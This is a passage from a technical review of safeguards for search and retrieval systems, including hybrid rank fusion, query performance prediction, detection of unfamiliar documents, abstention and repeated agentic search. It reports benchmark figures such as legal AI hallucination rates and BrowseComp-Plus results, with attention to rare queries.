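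In live testing, Best Match raised the click-through rate by more than 20%. This is good evidence that it helps people find something they want to open, but clicks are subject to position bias and don't measure recall. Because the ranker learns from logged clicks and also affects which results get clicked, a little-read trial can stay low in the ranking, although a recent date may partly make up for this. Systematic reviewers avoid this problem if they screen everything their query returns, since the ranking then changes only the order in which they read, but not if they stop after the first few pages.

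Newer legal research tools write an answer and cite cases and statutes for it. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues tested several of these tools on more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. The hallucination rate was 17% for Lexis+ AI and 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's tool 42%. The tools have changed since then, and some questions contained deliberate mistakes, so these rates don't apply to everyday use today.

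The errors arose at both stages. Sometimes the tool retrieved the wrong material, such as a case that used similar words but came from another jurisdiction or was no longer good law. Overruled cases are hard for a dense retriever to detect because the text of a decision doesn't change when a later court overrules it. At other times the tool had suitable material but misinterpreted it, or relied on a false premise in the question. Better retrieval would help with the first kind of error, and a lawyer can catch many of the others by reading the cited case.

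An answer can pass as accurate even when the search behind it was incomplete. For example, a tool might cite one case that supports the lawyer's argument and miss three that go against it. To measure recall, testers would need a full list of the relevant cases for each question, and compiling that list takes far more work than checking the citations in an answer.

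## Trials of safeguards

A hospital library or law firm usually can't retrain the search system it buys, but it can add safeguards. It can run a keyword search alongside the learned one, warn users when results look poor, or let a chat assistant refuse to answer or search again in different words. Researchers have tested several of these safeguards, but seldom on rare queries, where safeguards are needed most.

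### Combining keyword and vector search

BM25 and dense retrievers tend to fail on different queries, so running both should rescue some searches. An operator can't simply add their scores, because a BM25 score might be 23.7 and a dot product 0.81. Reciprocal rank fusion gets around this by using only each document's position:

$$\text{RRF}(d)=\sum_i\frac{1}{\kappa+\text{rank}_i(d)}$$

The sum covers every result list that contains the document. With the usual setting of $\kappa=60$, first place adds 1/61 (0.0164) and tenth place adds 1/70 (0.0143).

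Suppose a mechanic searches for the part number XR-4471, which appears on only one page, and each method can return up to ten results. BM25 returns only that page. The dense retriever fails to match the number and returns ten pages about other parts. In the combined ranking, the right page scores 0.0164, the same as the dense retriever's first result and higher than its other nine, so it ranks first or second.

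If the mechanic types "installation manual for pump XR-4471" instead, BM25 still puts the right page first, because the number is by far the rarest word. But its other nine results are now pages about installing pumps. Suppose six of these are also among the dense retriever's ten. Even a page that came tenth in both lists scores 2/70, or 0.0286, so all six rank above the right page. With longer lists, any page that both methods placed in their top 61 would rank above it. Rank fusion favours documents that both methods find, so a rare item that only BM25 finds can rank low in the combined results.

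*Balancing the Blend* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested combined search on 11 datasets in English and Chinese, with BGE-M3 as the dense retriever. The table shows nDCG@10 for five of the datasets and the average for all 11. The last column shows results for a method that rescores the documents from both lists with a small multi-vector model instead of fusing their ranks.

| | BM25 | Dense retriever | Both, rank fusion | Both, reranked |
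|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touché-2020 (arguments) | 0.650 | 0.390 | 0.604 | 0.618 |
| Financial questions | 0.328 | 0.532 | 0.471 | 0.508 |
| Chinese news questions | 0.222 | 0.543 | 0.440 | 0.624 |
| Long English documents | 0.634 | 0.489 | 0.646 | 0.680 |
| Duplicate forum questions | 0.401 | 0.408 | 0.463 | 0.465 |
| Average of all 11 | 0.528 | 0.540 | 0.586 | 0.638 |

Rank fusion scored lower than the better of the two methods on six of the 11 datasets, which Wang and colleagues call the "weakest link" effect. It scored higher on four and the same on one. But fusion beat the worse method on every dataset, so it is a useful safeguard for an operator who can't tell which method suits a collection. Always choosing the better method for each dataset would give an average score of 0.598, barely more than fusion's 0.586.

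For the query "france second world war normandy", the fused ranking scored 0.604, worse than both BM25 (0.624) and the dense retriever (0.784). The only page in both top tens was an irrelevant one about an American cemetery. It ranked third in one list and second in the other, which gave it a fused score of 0.0320 and put it first.

Reranking beat the better single method on nine of the 11 datasets. With a stronger dense retriever, however, a weaker reranker can make the results worse. On the forum questions, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 0.573 alone, 0.533 after rank fusion with BM25 and 0.504 after reranking by the multi-vector model, which has only 33 million parameters. A newer retriever also does not make BM25 unnecessary. On the long documents, a 12-billion-parameter KaLM-Embedding model scored 0.200, BM25 scored 0.634, and fusing the two gave 0.557.

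Wang and colleagues suggest choosing the method by query length, since BM25 did better on the short queries of Touché-2020 and the dense retriever on the longer Chinese news questions. These datasets also differ in language and subject, and the learned systems scored low on Touché-2020 partly because some of its passages had not been judged for relevance. Two of the researchers work for the company behind the database they used, and the reranking method is their own, so independent tests would help.

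### Predicting a bad result

Query performance prediction estimates how good a ranking is without anyone judging the results. An operator could use the estimate to warn the user or to send the query to another search method.

One standard predictor, NQC, measures how widely the scores of the top $k$ results are spread:

$$\text{NQC}(q)=\frac{1}{|s(q,C)|}\sqrt{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(s_i-\bar s)^2}$$

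Here $s_i$ is the score of result $i$ and $\bar s$ is the average. Dividing by $s(q,C)$, the score of the whole collection treated as one long document, makes the values comparable across queries. Before this division, scores of 20, 14, 9, 9 and 8 have a spread of 4.5, while scores of 10, 10, 9, 9 and 8 have a spread of 0.7. In the first set, at least one document clearly stands out.

Researchers have also designed predictors for dense retrievers. *Am I on the Right Track?* (2025) uses the score of the top result and the volume of the smallest box that contains the vectors of the query and its top results. For rerankers, *RAQG-QPP* (2026) draws on similar queries from a training set. A rare query has few close matches in that set, so the method could be weakest on the queries where a warning is most useful, although it can also generate new variants of the query.

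#### How well the predictions track quality

In *Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction*, Chifu, Déjean and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation between predictions and nDCG, which would be 1 for a perfect predictor. They tested BM25, the multi-vector model ColBERT, and SPLADE, which gives each word in the vocabulary a learned weight. The queries came from Robust04, which has 249, and from a set of 97 MS MARCO queries with fuller labels.

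| Predictor | BM25, Robust04 | BM25, MS MARCO | SPLADE, Robust04 | SPLADE, MS MARCO | ColBERT, Robust04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQC | 0.354 | −0.010 | 0.295 | 0.212 | 0.163 |
| NQC without the division | 0.407 | −0.123 | 0.439 | 0.401 | 0.244 |
| Overlap of results before and after expanding the query | 0.394 | 0.146 | 0.436 | 0.418 | 0.225 |
| Average BM25 score of top results | 0.459 | 0.149 | 0.279 | −0.116 | 0.188 |

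The highest correlation in the table, 0.459, accounts for about a fifth of the variation in ranking quality. Two predictors built on BERT did worse, with correlations of at most about 0.2. Chifu and colleagues describe a small spread of scores as a good sign, but the correlations for NQC on Robust04 are positive, so a larger spread went with better rankings.

Predictors with these correlations would make a poor warning system. If predicted and true quality both follow a bell curve, flagging the tenth of queries with the lowest predictions would catch only about 30% of the worst tenth at a correlation of 0.46. For ColBERT on Robust04, the best of the eight predictors tested had a correlation of 0.271, so it would catch about 20%. Flagging queries at random would catch 10%.

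A predictor that works on one collection may also fail on another. Differences between collections accounted for about 41% of the variation in the correlations, and differences between rankers for about 2%. When Chifu and colleagues used the predictions to choose a ranker for each query, they seldom got better results than with one ranker for all queries.

The tests didn't include a single-vector dense retriever or separate rare queries from common ones. Rare queries may well cause trouble, because a retriever biased towards the usual answer can give a wrong result a high score, and a predictor based on the top score would then predict success.

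#### Hard to find and hard to answer

Even a perfect warning about retrieval might not identify the questions that a chat assistant will get wrong. *Failing Forward*, an anonymous 2026 paper, took the hardest quarter of a set of web queries for each of three tasks: finding documents, writing an answer and judging relevance. Fewer than 10% of the queries were hard for all three tasks, and about half of those that were hard for a given task were hard for that task alone. That share would be 56% if difficulty were independent across tasks, so the overlap is close to chance.

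The language models wrote their answers without retrieved documents, so the experiment can't show whether poor retrieval leads to poor answers, though it presumably often does when a model depends on the documents. The paper's list of reasons for failed retrieval is more useful here, because it includes specific product terms and requests for numerical data. A language model proposed these reasons, and two graduate students who checked a sample of 50 queries agreed with about 81% of its labels.

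### Detecting unfamiliar documents

Query performance prediction can be done only after someone searches. *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking new documents before they enter the index. In the paper's example, a retriever that associates "Willow" only with a Taylor Swift song may return pages about the song when someone asks how Google's quantum chip Willow works.

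Their method, GradNormIR, measures how much the retriever would have to change to learn from a document. No queries exist yet, so the document $d$ serves as its own query, with a small random part of its representation set to zero. Its nearest neighbours in the collection serve as the relevant documents, and other documents close to those neighbours serve as hard negatives. The method then computes the contrastive loss $L_i$ for each of $p$ neighbours and averages the size of the gradient, the list of changes that training would push for:

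$$G(d)=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\lVert\nabla_\theta L_i\rVert$$

A large value suggests that the retriever's estimate of what $d$ resembles is unstable. Ko and colleagues used eight neighbours with four negatives each. They flagged a document if its value exceeded a typical value for 3,000 documents from Natural Questions, on which all the retrievers had trained. They treated a whole collection as unfamiliar if more than half of its documents were flagged.

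The test covered four dense retrievers on ten BEIR datasets, using queries whose relevant documents were known. BGE put the relevant document in its top 100 for 73% of all query-document pairs and for 65% of the pairs with a flagged document. The drop for the other three retrievers was between four and five percentage points. Flagged documents are therefore somewhat harder to find, but most are still found.

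The average also mixes very different results. On DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, BGE's rate fell from 60% to 31% for flagged documents, so the flag was a useful warning there. On SciFact, BGE found every flagged document. On TREC-COVID, the rate was about 16% for all documents and 15% for flagged ones, but this is weak evidence about familiarity because the median query had 529 relevant documents, and even a perfect top 100 could hold only 19% of them.

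GradNormIR may be more useful for decisions about whole collections. Ko and colleagues used it to choose among the four retrievers for each dataset, without any queries. It picked the best one for five of the ten datasets, and its worst choice scored 4.7 points below the best retriever on recall@100. In another test, the ten collections arrived one after another, and they retrained Contriever only when GradNormIR flagged the new collection, which led to six rounds of retraining. From the sixth collection onwards, this model did better than one retrained every time. They tried only one retriever and one order of arrival (alphabetical), so the advantage might not hold for others.

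The method also can't detect an unusual query for a familiar document. A page about hotels might pass the check and still be ranked badly when someone asks for hotels that don't allow dogs.

### Declining to answer

If a chat assistant's search brings back nothing useful, the assistant should say that it doesn't know, so it has to judge whether the retrieved text is enough to answer the question. Developers can instruct the language model to refuse when the text doesn't contain the answer, have a second model grade the passages, or ask the model for its confidence and set a minimum for answering.

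Any such test will allow some answers that the text doesn't support and cause some needless refusals when the text does contain the answer. The balance between these errors depends on how often the search succeeds. Suppose the test is right 90% of the time, both when the text is sufficient and when it isn't. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions in a well-covered language and 1,000 in a poorly covered one.

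| | Text is enough for 800 | Text is enough for 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with enough text | 720 | 360 |
| Answers without enough text | 20 | 60 |
| Needless refusals | 80 | 40 |
| Share of answers without enough text | 2.7% | 14.3% |

The same judge therefore lets through about five times as large a share of unsupported answers where retrieval is poor. The real gap could be wider, because a language model may also be worse at judging text in a language it handles less well.

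To choose a sensible minimum confidence, developers would need to know how often a system answers when it should decline and how often it declines when it should answer. They could measure the first rate with NoMIRACL's questions, which have no known relevant passage, and the second with MIRACL's answerable questions. ChatGPT's and Copilot's responses in the Tow Center's audit suggest that public services make both kinds of error.

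A language model's stated confidence can be a poor signal of whether its answer is right. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had language models search a fixed collection, answer 830 difficult questions and state their confidence as a percentage. Using BM25 for search, GPT-4.1 answered 15% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 69 points, which is the typical gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. Nearly all of that gap must be overconfidence, because confidence can't be 69 points below an accuracy of 15%. Requiring a stated confidence of at least 50% would have stopped few of its wrong answers.

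GPT-5 was much better calibrated, with an error of 14 points using BM25 and 9 using a stronger dense retriever. For most of the models, confidence was less reliable with the weaker retriever. This is a weakness in a safeguard, which matters most when the search has gone badly. A low calibration error also doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. A model that was right 15% of the time and always reported 15% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help users decide which answers to trust.

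### Searching again

A language-model agent can read the first results, notice that they aren't relevant and try another query. If "bad guy" doesn't work, the agent can try "villain", and it can search for each part of a five-part question separately. Some people argue that this makes the quality of the retriever less important.

Suppose a weak retriever finds the needed document in 20% of searches and a strong one in 50%. If searches are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 89% with the weak retriever and 99.9% with the strong one, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 11. But searches may not be independent, because a poor vector for the document, or an agent that never uses the right word, can make every query fail for the same reason.

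#### Changing the retriever under a fixed agent

BrowseComp-Plus allows a direct test because the retriever can change while the questions, collection and agent stay the same. The collection has 100,195 web pages, including about six human-checked evidence pages for each question. Each search returned the beginnings of five pages. The table compares BM25 with the dense retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Recall is the share of evidence pages that the agent saw across all its searches.

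| | Correct, BM25 | Correct, dense | Recall, BM25 | Recall, dense | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 61.7% | 79.0% | 22–23 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 24–26 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% | 35.5% | 52.6% | 18–19 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 23.0% | 50.8% | 10–11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 16.4% | 36.9% | 9–10 |

Repeated search made up for much of BM25's disadvantage. When Chen and colleagues entered each full question as a single query, BM25's top five results contained 1.2% of the evidence and the dense retriever's contained 14.5%, about 12 times as much. After GPT-5 had searched more than 20 times, the dense retriever's recall was only 1.3 times as high as BM25's.

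GPT-5 answered 44% of the questions wrongly with BM25 and 30% with the dense retriever. More searching barely narrowed a similar gap for gpt-oss-120B. It did 15 points better with the dense retriever at low effort, when it made about two searches per question, and 14 points better at high effort, when it made about 19. The retriever matters less in relative terms, but someone who relies on the answers still gets many more wrong ones with BM25.

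Most of the remaining errors seem to come from the search, since GPT-4.1 answered 93% of the questions correctly when it received all the evidence pages directly. Some errors come from showing GPT-4.1 only the beginning of each page. Letting it open whole pages raised its accuracy with the dense retriever from 35% to 44%.

The test leaves out some of the hardest cases. Chen and colleagues had o3 search the web for evidence, and annotators then checked and supplemented what it found. The test excludes 436 of the original 1,266 questions, some because pages wouldn't load and others because neither o3 nor the annotators could find enough evidence. MS MARCO leaves out hard questions in much the same way.

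The collection is also small. When Chen and colleagues made it about 98 times as large by adding millions of other pages, the dense retriever's advantage shrank. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% using the dense retriever but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% using BM25. The order of the retrievers stayed the same, as they point out, but the gap fell from 6.9 points to 1.7. They tested only two weak agents on the larger collection, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap could be quite different for today's agents.

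A newer proposal, *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), removes the retriever and has an agent search the BrowseComp-Plus pages with ordinary terminal tools, without an index. These tools can look for an exact string, so a part number should be easy to find, but the agent has to guess the right string first.

#### Rare names in five languages

Pengpun and colleagues studied entity linking, in which an agent matches names in captioned images to Wikipedia articles, and reported results for rare items separately. The captions are in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Tamil or Vietnamese, and the agent can search English Wikipedia up to 20 times. They compared two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, only one of which was trained to reason at length before answering. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each version gained or lost when it could search.

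| | All names | Rarest 5% by Wikipedia language editions | Rarest 5% by Wikidata facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, dense retriever | +3.8 | +18.8 | +16.6 |
| Reasoning model, BM25 | +1.7 | +12.2 | +12.1 |
| Non-reasoning model, BM25 | −4.9 | +12.6 | +10.1 |

Search helped far more with rare names than with names in general. The model can already answer questions about many famous names without search, so searching for them adds little, and bad results can introduce errors. An operator who looked only at the first column might have switched search off for the non-reasoning model, even though it helped greatly with rare names.

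The choice of retriever also mattered more for rare names. With the reasoning model, the dense retriever beat BM25 by about 2 points across all names, but by 6.6 points on names with the fewest language editions. This counts against the idea that rewriting makes the retriever unimportant, at least for rare items. But it isn't a strong test of long searches, because the model searched only once in 68% of cases with the dense retriever.

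The non-reasoning model's second search was the most likely to find the right article, and later ones succeeded much less often. With BM25, the share of queries that repeated the previous one word for word rose from 0.3% to 34% by the end of the longest series of searches. Only 12% of cases involved five or more searches, so the 34% comes from a small and difficult group. The reasoning model usually stopped searching before such a decline could happen.

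Even the best system got 36% of the names with the fewest language editions wrong, compared with 12% of all names. In 72% of all its errors, no search returned the right article. One Japanese caption used 米, a newspaper abbreviation for the United States. The model took it for a surname, searched for "Mi surname" and never tried "United States", the kind of misunderstanding that better wording of the query can't fix.

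The study also leaves out the worst case for an obscure name, because every name in the test has an English Wikipedia article.

### Which trials included rare queries?

Of these trials, only the entity-linking study reports separate results for rare items, and it also covers languages that English-centred training tends to neglect. However, it measures rarity using Wikipedia and Wikidata rather than how often people search for a name. The questions in BrowseComp-Plus are presumably all rare searches, but it has no common questions for comparison, so it can't show whether a safeguard works less well on rare ones.

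The results for rank fusion and query performance prediction are averages over whole sets of queries. GradNormIR looks for unfamiliar material, but its trials used English datasets and didn't separate unusual queries from ordinary ones. The confidence figures for declining to answer are also for all 830 questions combined.

The same is largely true of safeguards that change the documents or the training data. Taghavi and colleagues used document expansion to target names that retrievers tend to miss, but evaluated it on whole collections, and the relabelling studies reported averages for each dataset. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke tested randomised display in simulations. Sampling for missed documents is easier to focus on a known weakness, because a reviewer can draw a separate sample from any category that seems at risk.

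A better test of combined search would need little new data. Researchers could group existing queries by how many documents contain each query's rarest word, then report the scores for each group. The forum dataset that Wang and colleagues used has 1,570 queries, so the tenth with the rarest words would still contain 157, but their MS MARCO sample has only 43 queries in all.
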